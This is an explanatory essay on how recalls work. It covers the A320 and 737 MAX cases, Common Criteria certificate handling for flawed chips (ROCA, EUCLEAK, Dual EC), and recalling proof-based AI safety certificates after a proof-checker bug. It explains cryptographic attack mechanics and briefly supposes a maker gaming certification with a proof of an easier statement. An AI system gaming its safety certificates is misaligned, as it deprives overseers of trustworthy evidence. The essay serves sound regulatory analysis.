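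Radiation can do this because a single high-energy particle may flip a bit in a chip from 0 to 1. Daniels (2026) describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. Several channels perform the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. On the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and the other developers also kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit flipped, so the software could detect and restore a damaged copy. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't cross-check, but calls this a guess. A proof about the source code would probably not have revealed such a fault, since most of these proofs assume that memory keeps what the program stored there.

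EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) on the day of the Airbus announcement. The directive describes the worst case as an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, strong enough to overload the aircraft's structure. It required operators to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before the first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. It also prohibited them from reinstalling L104 afterwards or converting any other aircraft to an affected configuration.

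The one exception allowed an operator to fly an unrepaired aircraft to a place that could do the work, in at most three flights, carrying no passengers and avoiding routes far from a diversion airport.

The FAA issued a parallel directive the same day. The version published in January, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), adopts the European text under the agreement between the two authorities. It covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 had an affected configuration. The FAA estimated three hours of labour for each of these, or $255, for a total of $140,250. It had no figure for parts, and the estimate excludes cancelled flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, helped to spread the order. Its *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025) urged authorities in Asia and the Pacific to check which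 of their aircraft the order covered, and its regional office relayed an EASA briefing.

Around 6,000 aircraft needed the change, about 60% of the A320-family aircraft in service, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Many airlines did the work overnight. By the morning of 29 November, American Airlines had four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix, and Wizz Air had none. But Jetstar and All Nippon Airways each cancelled around 90 flights, and Avianca, with 70% of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December. By 1 December, Airbus (2025) counted fewer than 100 aircraft still waiting, so operators had restored more than 98% of the affected aircraft within three days of the order.

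### Why going back was faster than going forward

Operators could move this quickly because L103+ was already approved, so Airbus did not have to design and test a correction or persuade EASA that it introduced no new fault. L103+ had also flown in ordinary service. Mechanics knew how to install it, and on most aircraft could do so in a few hours between flights.

Some older aircraft, about 1,000 according to Aviation Week, also needed different hardware. Industry sources quoted by RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, expected the grounding to be brief for only about two-thirds of the affected jets. Either the harder repairs went faster than people feared or fewer aircraft needed them.

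Reverting an update usually means losing an improvement. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* says L104 was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, so the airlines gave up that protection to remove a possible danger. An earlier version may also have a known flaw. Years ago, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring A320 operators to move to version L97+ of the same computer's software, to help it detect blocked sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Two earlier directives had already required replacements. An airline that reverted too far would bring back the problems those orders were meant to remove.

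EASA replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, after a two-week public consultation in April. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) identifies the affected computers by part number and gives operators seven days to update the flight manuals of affected aircraft. It also allows later computers in place of L103+, if Airbus's instructions allow them on the aircraft and they are not the affected version. Airbus can therefore release a corrected successor without each airline having to request an alternative method of compliance.

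The cause was still unsettled in May 2026, when Daniels noted that the NTSB was still investigating and that Airbus had released nothing further. The French BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports preliminary American data that the drop probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. The switchover and corrupted-data explanations are compatible, since corrupted data could itself cause a switchover. But if the older software had the same switchover fault, going back to it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

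Safety engineers were surprised that a working design had got worse. One of them, replying to Les Chambers in the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), wrote that the makers had apparently got it right, then developed the system further and got it wrong. Thales had reportedly told Reuters that the function in question relied on software outside its responsibility. EASA didn't have to settle who was at fault before issuing its order, because the order named the version to remove and not a company.

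### The 737 MAX and the pilots in the safety analysis

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with engines that were larger and further forward than on older 737s. This changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the oncoming air, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). If a sensor beside the nose showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Each activation could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and last more than nine seconds. If the pilots corrected the tilt while the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

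Boeing accepted the single sensor because it assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and counteract it within about four seconds. A false activation in normal flight would then be manageable rather than catastrophic. Designers have to meet much stricter requirements for a failure that could destroy the aircraft, and a single sensor would have been very hard to justify under them.

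There was evidence against it before the aircraft entered service. A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested only how pilots reacted to the stabiliser's movement. A false sensor reading would also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, and the crew would have to make sense of them all at once.

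On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive, which can be compared with the A320 order.

| | 737 MAX, 7 November 2018 | A320, 28 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event behind the directive | Crash with 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
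| Time since the event | 9 days | 29 days |
| Required action | Add instructions to the flight manual | Remove the suspect software |
| Deadline | 3 days | Before the next flight |
| What then protected passengers | The pilots' response | An earlier approved version |

The 2018 directive told crews how to recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor, but it didn't name MCAS. It left the design in service and relied on pilots to respond correctly under pressure, an assumption the crash had called into question. Crews knew more than before, and Boeing was working on new software. But in December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the design wasn't corrected. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing finished the software.

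Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its pilots had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the instructions required, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could hardly turn the stabiliser by hand.

China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, and EASA followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA, the authority responsible for the design, announced that it saw no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two flights. Foreign authorities had acted before the one that knew the design best, which is the reverse of the usual order.

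### Twenty months to restore one approval

Every 737 MAX had flown with MCAS, so there was no earlier version without it to go back to. Removing MCAS would have left an aircraft that handled differently from the one the FAA had approved. Boeing had to develop a new design, and the authorities had to examine it while nearly 400 aircraft stood idle.

The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, 616 days after imposing it. The new software compared both sensors and disabled MCAS if they disagreed by too much. It normally allowed only one activation for each steep-angle event, and limited the movement so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to install this software, update the cockpit displays, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and fly the aircraft without passengers.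 Pilots needed new training, including simulator time.

The FAA had published these conditions as a proposal that August and considered the comments, a step it skips in emergencies. With the aircraft grounded, a longer review cost money but did not put passengers at risk.

Other authorities made their own decisions this time. EASA did its own assessment and approved the aircraft's return to service in January 2021 with some extra conditions, and China approved it only in December 2021. An agreement that lets one authority rely on another's judgement saves time, as it did with the A320, but it depends on trust in that judgement, and the FAA had lost some of that trust.

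A design approved after a recall can still have faults. In September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported on a different fault that could disconnect an automated flight guidance system during an aborted landing.

### What a recall depends on

An authority first has to find the affected aircraft. Every airliner is on a national register, so the authority knows whom to contact, but the register can't identify which aircraft run a flawed version of a program. ch-aviation (2025), an airline data service, reports that American Airlines first expected about 340 aircraft to need the A320 repair, then cut the number to 209 after clarification from Airbus. Only eight of Turkish Airlines' 177 Airbus narrowbodies were affected. Without records of which software each aircraft ran, both airlines would have had to ground and inspect their entire Airbus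 narrowbody fleets.

EASA's rules require the holder of a design approval to report a possible unsafe condition to the regulator within 72 hours of identifying it, and immediately if the danger is serious. The holder should normally send its first findings and planned measures within 30 days. Manufacturers must also collect reports of errors and near misses, and the guidance recommends keeping all safety reports because their significance may become clear only later.

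The rules can't make up for a poor report. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and saved it by switching off the stabiliser's motor. According to the Indonesian investigators, their written report mentioned neither that step nor the continuous shaking of the control column. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked the most important information.

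For the A320, finding the cause took much longer than repairing the aircraft. The directive came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and almost every aircraft was ready about three days later. If each of the 6,000 aircraft made four flights a day, they made about 700,000 flights in those 29 days. A faster repair would have reduced that exposure very little.

Once an authority knows about a flaw, it can set a deadline for fixing it based on the risk. Suppose a flaw adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash to each flight. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft making 24,000 flights a day would then have, on average, nearly one extra crash a year. A fleet of 60 flying at the same rate would have less than one a century, so the larger fleet needs the fix much sooner. An authority may allow months for work on a slow-growing crack, seven days for a change to a manual, and no further flights when a computer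 might overstress the aircraft.

The strictest deadline is practical only because an aircraft is safe when parked. EASA's directive took effect between flights, so nobody had to change software in the air, and it allowed ferry flights for aircraft stranded away from a workshop. In the United States, the FAA can refuse even a ferry flight if the aircraft can't make it safely.

An authority must also be willing to act before it is sure. EASA issued its 2025 directive when it had identified L104 only as a "possible contributing factor". The FAA had far more serious evidence after the Lion Air crash but chose a weaker measure.

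The cost of being wrong helps to explain the difference. A precautionary recall makes sense on average when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the suspected flaw is real, *L* is the loss the recall would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the recall. Suppose *p* is one in twenty. If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the recall, the expected benefit is five times the cost, and the authority should act. If the recall costs ten times as much, the benefit is only half the cost, and the same evidence no longer justifies it. EASA could ask for a few hours' work on most aircraft. In November 2018, the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX only for an unknown number of months, with no replacement software ready. This doesn't excuse keeping the aircraft in service after the December estimate, but it does mean that a manufacturer with an approved fallback makes it easier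 for a regulator to act on a suspicion.

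## How security certification handles a flaw in a shared part

Unlike aviation regulators, which can ground an unsafe aircraft, the authorities that certify computer security usually can't stop anyone from using a product. But they have long experience with certificates that depend on other certificates. Most of them use the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) counted 5,394 products certified under it by November 2023.

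A developer who wants a certificate writes a *security target*, which describes the product, the threats it faces and the protection it offers. Many developers start from a ready-made set of requirements for their type of product, such as smart cards. An independent laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a national authority reviews its work and issues the certificate. Evaluations have seven levels, and the higher ones require more evidence and cost more. Most evaluations cost hundreds of thousands of euros.

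Like a safety proof, the certificate depends on assumptions about the product's surroundings. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose security target assumes its network connection is already secure.

### How a smart card inherits flaws from its chip

The bottom layer of a smart card is a chip, usually supplied with a library of code for encryption and digital signatures. The card maker adds an operating system and applications, such as a payment program or an electronic passport.

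In *composite certification*, a laboratory first evaluates the chip and its library. Evaluators of the finished card then reuse that result and check that the upper layers follow the chip maker's security instructions, but they don't repeat the full examination of the chip. This saves a lot of work when dozens of cards use the same chip, but a flaw the chip's evaluators missed can pass into every card built on it.

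To find out how far such a flaw could spread, Janovsky and colleagues searched the public documents of every certified product for references to other certificates. They trained a program to distinguish references to a reused component from references to an earlier version of the same product, with about 90% accuracy. About 62% of smart cards reused something from another certified product, compared with under 3% of products unrelated to smart cards. The ten most relied-on products were all chips, and 23% of the smart cards with valid certificates depended on at least one of them.

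A reference doesn't prove that a flaw will spread, because a card may not use the faulty function. The researchers examined 245 references by hand, in 15 groups of connected products. In 170 (69%), the product used the whole component. The rest shared only some parts or reused earlier evaluation work. The largest group, with 707 products, was too big to check by hand.

A product's certificate can also outlast the certificates of the parts it depends on. A certificate normally lasts five years, and the German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest part of a composite product every 18 months. Yet 23% of the references in German smart-card evaluations were to certificates older than 18 months, compared with 1% in Dutch ones. Eight certificates for the KoCoBox MED+, a German device, relied on a smart card whose certificate had already been archived, in the latest cases almost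 three years earlier.

### What happens when a certified product changes

A certificate covers one version of a product, so a developer who fixes a bug creates an uncertified version. The procedure for handling this is called *assurance continuity*. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the minimum a country must do for other countries to recognise the result.

The developer first writes an *impact analysis report*, which identifies the certified version, describes every change, and lists the parts of the original evidence that need updating. The developer also tests the new version. The authority that issued the certificate then reads the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.

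| Route | When it applies | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Minor change | Mostly the developer | The old certificate also covers the new version |
| Re-evaluation | Major change | An independent laboratory, reusing earlier results | A new certificate |
| Re-assessment | Same product, new attacks | The original laboratory | A report that can extend or end the certificate's validity |

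Maintenance covers only the effect of the developer's changes. Suppose researchers publish a new attack on a card in March, and in April the card's maker corrects a spelling mistake in an error message. The authority can extend the certificate to the April version, even though the attack works on both versions. CCDB states that only re-evaluation or re-assessment provides assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate.

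The certificate's holder normally requests a re-assessment and can choose whether to publish the result. If the product fails, the authority archives the certificate unless the holder publishes the lower level of resistance that the product reached, in which case the certificate stays valid. This rule encourages holders to disclose a failure, but a buyer who sees only that the certificate is valid could miss the lower rating.

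Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2025) recommends regular re-assessment, for example once a year, when other products build on a certificate. It also requires certificate holders to report vulnerabilities immediately and reserves the right to revoke a certificate if someone finds an exploitable vulnerability.

### The dispute over minor and major changes

CCDB gives no fixed method for telling a minor change from a major one. The number of altered lines is not a reliable guide, since a tiny edit can undermine a product's security and a large one can have no effect on it. A bug fix can be minor or major, and several minor changes can add up to a major one.

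The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity* (2024) gives examples for smart cards. A change to the codes a card returns after a command is usually minor, while a change to how it checks a PIN is major. Even moving an unaltered cryptographic library to a different kind of memory is major, although the laboratory may be able to skip the attack tests if it has seen enough similar cases.

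Huynh, in *A Multi-Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance*, calls the extreme cases easy and the middle ones "extremely fuzzy". The problem is worst for products that are updated often, such as mobile devices. Huynh suggests several grades of change, each with its own required tests, as the United States has for cryptographic modules.

A repair to security code will usually count as a major change, so the patches that customers need most tend to take longest to certify. Until a patch is certified, a customer who has to use certified products can keep the flawed version with its certificate or install the repaired version without one. Programmers are ordinarily advised to update a flawed component, but Janovsky and colleagues point out that this advice is hard to follow when each significant update needs another formal evaluation.

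They also found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. That can be reasonable when nobody can update the part, but cards already in use may still perform the flawed function after the certificate stops covering it.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

In Janovsky and colleagues' study, the 2012 certificate with the widest reach was for an Infineon chip. Another 77 products depended on that certificate directly or indirectly. The chip's library contained a flaw called ROCA, which researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues made public in October 2017.

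ROCA affected RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. To create an RSA key, a device picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. The method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. To save time, Infineon's library chose primes of the form

*k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. A small example shows what this gives away. If *M* is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large prime divided by 210 can leave any of 48 remainders. Powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. With the much larger *M* that the library used, the formula excluded nearly all possible primes.

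The researchers used this pattern to recover the primes from a public key. They estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core, at a rental cost of less than $100. The more common 2,048-bit key would take about 141 years on one core, but an attacker could rent many cores at once and break it for roughly $20,000 to $40,000. Anyone could recognise a weak key almost instantly, because the product of two such primes follows the same pattern.

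Infineon said that BSI had certified the key-generation function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Besides identity cards, the flaw affected security keys for logging in to websites and, in many computers, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and helps check that the computer starts up safely.

In Estonia, people use identity cards to sign contracts and log in to public services. At the end of August 2017, the researchers warned the government that about 760,000 cards were affected. The government announced the problem in September but left the cards in use while engineers prepared a repair. On 3 November it suspended the affected cards' digital certificates, which link each card's keys to its owner and are separate from the chip's Common Criteria certificate.

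Most people didn't need a new card, because they could use a card reader and a home computer to create new keys on the card and download new certificates. By the end of March 2018, cardholders had renewed nearly half a million cards, most of them remotely.

As with the A320's older software, the repair was quick because an alternative was already available. The chips could also use elliptic curves, a different kind of cryptography that ROCA didn't affect. Without that option, Estonia would have had to replace the cards. But seven years later a researcher found a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code too.

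What happened to the Common Criteria certificates is harder to trace. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lists five certificates between 2012 and 2020 for the M7892 B11, an Infineon chip supplied with the flawed library. BSI therefore continued to certify the chip after the flaw was discovered.

For the products built on such chips, even finding the affected certificates was difficult. Janovsky recalls in slides that the public vulnerability record named a version of the library inside TPM firmware, so readers had to search the certificates for it. That experience helped inspire *Chain of trust*. An earlier paper from the same project, *sec-certs* (2023), had introduced an automatic way to match known vulnerabilities to certified products.

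### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found the flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve code, which he called EUCLEAK. It affects a signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the device chooses a new secret number, *k*, and calculates:

signature = (message code + *r* × private key) ÷ *k*

Here *r* is a number that the device publishes with the signature. Everything in the equation is public except *k* and the private key, so anyone who learns one *k* can solve for the private key. (The arithmetic uses remainders, as in RSA, but the same reasoning applies.)

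Infineon's library divided by *k* using a version of Euclid's algorithm, which carries out a series of smaller divisions. The time each one took depended on the numbers involved. Roche measured these times by recording the chip's electromagnetic signals with a probe held near it. The library first multiplied *k* by a random number to hide it, but that number had only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

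An attacker needs a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment, and then between an hour and a day of computing. NinjaLab advises people to keep using an affected security key, because it is still safer than having none.

The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for at least 14 years. Roche's count of about 80 evaluations comes from 77 certification reports, and there were another 27 maintenance reports. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be about one in 4,600. More probably, the evaluations missed it for shared reasons. They often reused earlier results, and Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on this version of Euclid's algorithm, which some programmers considered safe.

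EUCLEAK affected YubiKey 5 security keys with firmware older than 5.7, and Infineon's TPMs. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports that the company's iShield Key 1 also inherited the flaw. Other products with Infineon chips were unaffected because their makers had written their own libraries. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI said that official German identity documents don't use the vulnerable combination of chip and library.

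| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2024 | NinjaLab informs Infineon and the French and German authorities |
| 26 July 2024 | Infineon reports a working repair |
| 3 September 2024 | Roche publishes the attack; the repair has no certificate yet |
| About 9 September 2024 | BSI certifies a chip with a choice of repaired and affected libraries |
| 2–14 October 2024 | BSI certifies three sets of repaired TPM software |
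| 10 July 2025 | BSI certifies another chip with a choice of repaired and affected libraries |

BSI (2024) issued the first of the TPM certificates on 2 October, 68 days after Infineon had a working repair and 166 days after NinjaLab's warning. BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* dates the other two to 9 and 14 October. The September date assumes the usual five-year term for a certificate that the website sec-certs lists as valid until 8 September 2029.

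The certificates for repaired TPMs are what one would expect after a flaw, but the chip certificates are more surprising. In a follow-up talk, *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) showed nine chips with new certificates at the highest level of resistance to attack and labelled each one "Vulnerable ECC Library". Under the July 2025 certificate, issued after the talk and valid until July 2030, card makers can choose from four versions of the library. Roche lists three of them as affected and only version 3.35.001 as repaired.

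BSI did not necessarily certify a product it knew to be insecure. Its report states that no attack by a highly capable attacker succeeded, provided that card makers apply all the measures the developer requires. Those measures might rule out ECDSA with the older versions or add protection. But a buyer who knows only that a card contains a certified chip can't tell which version of the library the card uses, or whether the card maker followed the instructions.

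BSI told heise online, for its article *EUCLEAK*, that some products could receive updates, while others might need "risk management". Roche says nobody can update the library in the vast majority of affected chips once they are in use. Yubico, for example, doesn't allow firmware updates on its keys, so those sold before May 2024 will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

### Dual EC, a flawed standard

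The flaws in the two Infineon cases were in one company's code, but the flaw in the random-number generator Dual EC was in an official standard, which is the equivalent of an accredited specification.

In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four random-number generators, including Dual EC, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST runs a validation programme with Canada, in which laboratories check that cryptographic modules implement approved methods correctly. US federal agencies generally have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information.

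Devices make secret keys from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. Dual EC, a random number generator, uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which the standard supplies. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and uses *s* × *Q* to produce its output and *s* × *P* to produce its next secret number.

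Now suppose someone chose the points so that *P* = *e* × *Q*, and kept the number *e*. That person can take the output point and multiply it by *e*:

*e* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*e* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The result gives the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. NIST did not advise against Dual EC until September 2013, after newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard. NIST removed the generator from its draft revision in April 2014. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA has the number *e*, but the danger was real. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers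 discovered that somebody had replaced Juniper's point *Q* with another one.

The standard let developers generate their own points, which would have removed the risk. But OpenSSL's developers, who maintain a widely used cryptographic library, learned that a module had to use the published points, and so keep the weakness, to pass validation.

Validation could also miss a generator that didn't work at all. In December 2013 the OpenSSL developers announced that the Dual EC code in their validated module had a bug that made it fail whenever a program tried to use it. They concluded that nobody had ever used it. They decided not to repair the code because any change to a validated module took considerable time and money, and they later removed it.

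Withdrawing Dual EC caused much less disruption than it might have, because most of the validated modules that included it also had another approved generator. NIST could therefore tell users to switch generators by changing a setting. If Dual EC had been the only approved generator, every validated module would have needed new code and a new validation.

### Suspension and withdrawal under the EU scheme

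Regulation 2024/482 created EUCC, a single European Union scheme that has replaced the member states' separate Common Criteria schemes. EUCC's rules have applied since 27 February 2025, and BSI (2025) has since certified an Infineon chip under them.

A certificate holder who learns of a possible vulnerability must record it and analyse its effect. The holder must also warn the certificate holders of any certified products that build on the vulnerable one. Infineon, for example, would have to warn the makers of certified cards that use its chips. After ROCA, outsiders had to search through certificates to find out which products were affected, a problem this duty addresses.

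If the vulnerability probably means that the product no longer meets the terms of its certificate, the holder must send the certification body a report without undue delay. The report has to cover the effect on the product, how close anyone is to a practical attack, and whether a repair is possible. What happens next depends on the answer:

- If attackers could exploit the flaw in the product's intended surroundings and no repair is possible, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.
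- If a repair is possible, the holder proposes one and the certification body reviews the certificate. It can then confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with a new one that covers the same functions or different ones.

During a review, the certification body can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days. The national authority can extend the suspension in justified cases, up to a total of one year. The holder has to tell buyers about the suspension and the reasons for it, except for details that would help an attacker.

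The regulation is also meant to shorten the wait for patches. A developer can have its procedure for producing and installing patches evaluated as part of the original certification. If a critical vulnerability appears, the developer can release a patch at once, and customers can install it while the laboratory is still evaluating it. The developer must submit the patch to the laboratory within five working days. This helps only if the product can accept updates, which most of the chips affected by EUCLEAK can't.

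Withdrawing a chip's certificate doesn't automatically withdraw the certificates of the cards that use it. Each card maker has to analyse its own product. This avoids punishing makers whose cards never use the faulty function, but a flaw in a widely used chip could lead to dozens of separate reviews. Withdrawal also doesn't stop people from using the cards, unless another law or a contract requires a valid certificate.

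The EUCLEAK dates suggest that the normal 42-day suspension period may be too short for a flaw in a shared library. If BSI had suspended the TPM certificates on the day Infineon announced a working repair, the suspension period would have run out almost four weeks before the first repaired TPM received a certificate.

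## What a recall of proof-based AI certificates would involve

Researchers who want proofs to decide which AI systems may run have written much more about granting approval than about withdrawing it. The strictest proposal, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only proof-carrying code. Similar checks would control DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

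Tegmark and Omohundro compare proof-based certification to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. They write that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That holds only if the proof checker is sound, and they don't discuss what should happen if someone finds a flaw in the checker once the hardware is in use. Some of their other ideas would matter in a recall, including expiry dates, remote shutdown and rules for changing the rules.

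Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, come closer to describing a recall procedure. The monitors, backup systems and fixed approval periods they propose would help after an error in the world model, but their main text has no procedure for a flawed checker or specification. A monitor that looks for departures from the world model may not detect a false proof.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that a regulator can suspend or revoke, for example after an incident or when the evidence behind them turns out to be inaccurate. A tamper-evident public log would show every revocation to insurers, regulators and operators at the same time, but the regulator would still have to work out which systems are affected and how to restore their certificates.

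### From an advisory to a verdict

A recall would start with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) is an advisory for the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. In it, Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their stored proofs on the repaired kernel. He or she also warned that if anyone had used Lean proofs as evidence for Common Criteria or aviation software certification, that evidence would lack a basis until the proofs were rechecked.

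The list of affected versions is easy to get wrong. Brossard listed every Lean release up to 4.31.0 as affected and wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix. But Lean's developers date the fixed version, 4.32.2, to 28 July, and VulnCheck's *lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections* lists every earlier version as affected. An authority that searched its records using Brossard's range would have missed any certificate that relied on 4.32.1.

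Standard severity scores are not much help either. VulnCheck rates the bug "medium", at 6.8 out of 10, although it lets an attacker prove anything. That score excludes harm to other systems, but Brossard included the systems that rely on Lean's proofs and still got only 7.1. Neither score measures how many certificates a bug undermines, so an authority would need its own scale.

The authority would next look up which certificates depend on an affected version, and it could sometimes shorten that list without rerunning anything. According to Trail of Bits, the string-handling flaw behind its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses. But Schiller rebuilt Alpöge's proof in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) and found that it depends only on Lean's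 three standard axioms. A proof that exploited the string flaw would have depended on an additional axiom.

Schiller also traced everything the proof mentions, directly or indirectly, and found 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items. An authority could use the same kind of search to find every certificate whose proof mentions a faulty definition. Some of those certificates would not need the definition. The Riemann proof, for instance, includes a geometric condition that its author defined as "true", and Schiller found no step that uses any information from it. The search would miss certificates affected by something the world model omits, because there would be no definition to search for.

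The authority would then replay the remaining proofs on the repaired checker and on an independent one. If both accept a proof of the original statement, the system is still proved safe relative to its world model. If either rejects it, the claim may still be true, because a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. The maker would look for a new proof while the authority looked for a counterexample, a situation in the world model where the system breaks its specification. A counterexample would mean that the claim is false and the system has to change. The case would stay open until someone found a new proof or a counterexample.

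### What the authority must have kept

Nobody can replay a certificate that records only "checked and accepted". The most useful thing to keep is the full proof object, the file of elementary steps that a checker reads. An authority that has only the source code must first run it through the right version of the proof assistant, a step it could skip if it had the proof object. Schiller's rebuild of the Riemann proof took 52 hours on 20 processor cores and produced 98 gigabytes of output.

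Some proofs leave out steps that a checker would need. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a proof in which compiled programs did many of the calculations and Lean accepted their results. An independent kernel can replay the rest of the proof but not those calculations. Trusting them is risky, because the researchers obtained a proof of False from a toy program that Lean had compiled from an out-of-date definition. They also produced a second proof in which the kernel does every calculation. An authority could require proofs of the second kind from the start, but checking would be slower.

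The authority also needs the exact specification and world model, and a way to show that nobody has altered them. The usual tool is a digest, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its digest will almost certainly change. Schiller recorded one for the Riemann archive, along with the versions of Lean and its mathematical library. Another researcher had reported a successful replay of 175,187 modules, the same number as in Schiller's copy, but Schiller points out that the files could still differ. In a recall, a maker could exploit such uncertainty by submitting a valid proof of a slightly easier statement.

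*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) lists recording policy versions and checker settings as future work. The authority should also keep its own copies of these records, because a maker that had cheated would have a strong motive to get rid of its own.

### An invented recall of 400 systems

Suppose an authority has certified 400 AI systems with one proof checker, and a researcher publishes a proof of False that several versions of the checker accept. The numbers in this example are invented.

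| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Certified with an unaffected version | 60 |
| Both checkers accept the old proof | 322 |
| A checker rejects the old proof, and the maker finds a new one | 12 |
| A checker rejects the old proof, and the authority finds a counterexample | 2 |
| A checker rejects the old proof, and the case is still open after a month | 4 |

The authority uses its records to clear 60 systems immediately. If each of the other 340 proofs takes ten minutes on each of two checkers, replaying them takes about 113 hours of computing, or 11 hours on ten machines. By the next morning, the authority has confirmed 382 of the 400 certificates.

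The other 18 take far longer. Most fail for minor reasons, such as a step that the old version wrongly let people skip, and their makers repair them within a couple of weeks. The two systems whose claims turned out to be false need new designs. The four open cases are harder to settle because neither the authority nor the makers can show whether those systems are safe. The authority has to decide in advance who bears the consequences of that uncertainty. If it follows the aviation rule, the maker does, and the certificate lapses after a fixed time.

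### How long a replay takes

Ten minutes per proof is plausible for a large proof today. De Moura reports that con-leche, one of Lean's newer kernels, checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads (streams of work run in parallel). At the same rate, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about nine minutes, and a billion lines would take about 11 hours. Line count is only a rough guide to checking time, because one short line can require a long calculation.

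Building a proof from source takes much more computing power than checking a stored one. The machine that Buzzard borrowed to compile the Fermat proof had 96 cores and, as he writes on Xena, 500 gigabytes of memory. Few regulators keep such a machine ready for emergencies, which is another reason to store proofs in a form that a checker can read directly.

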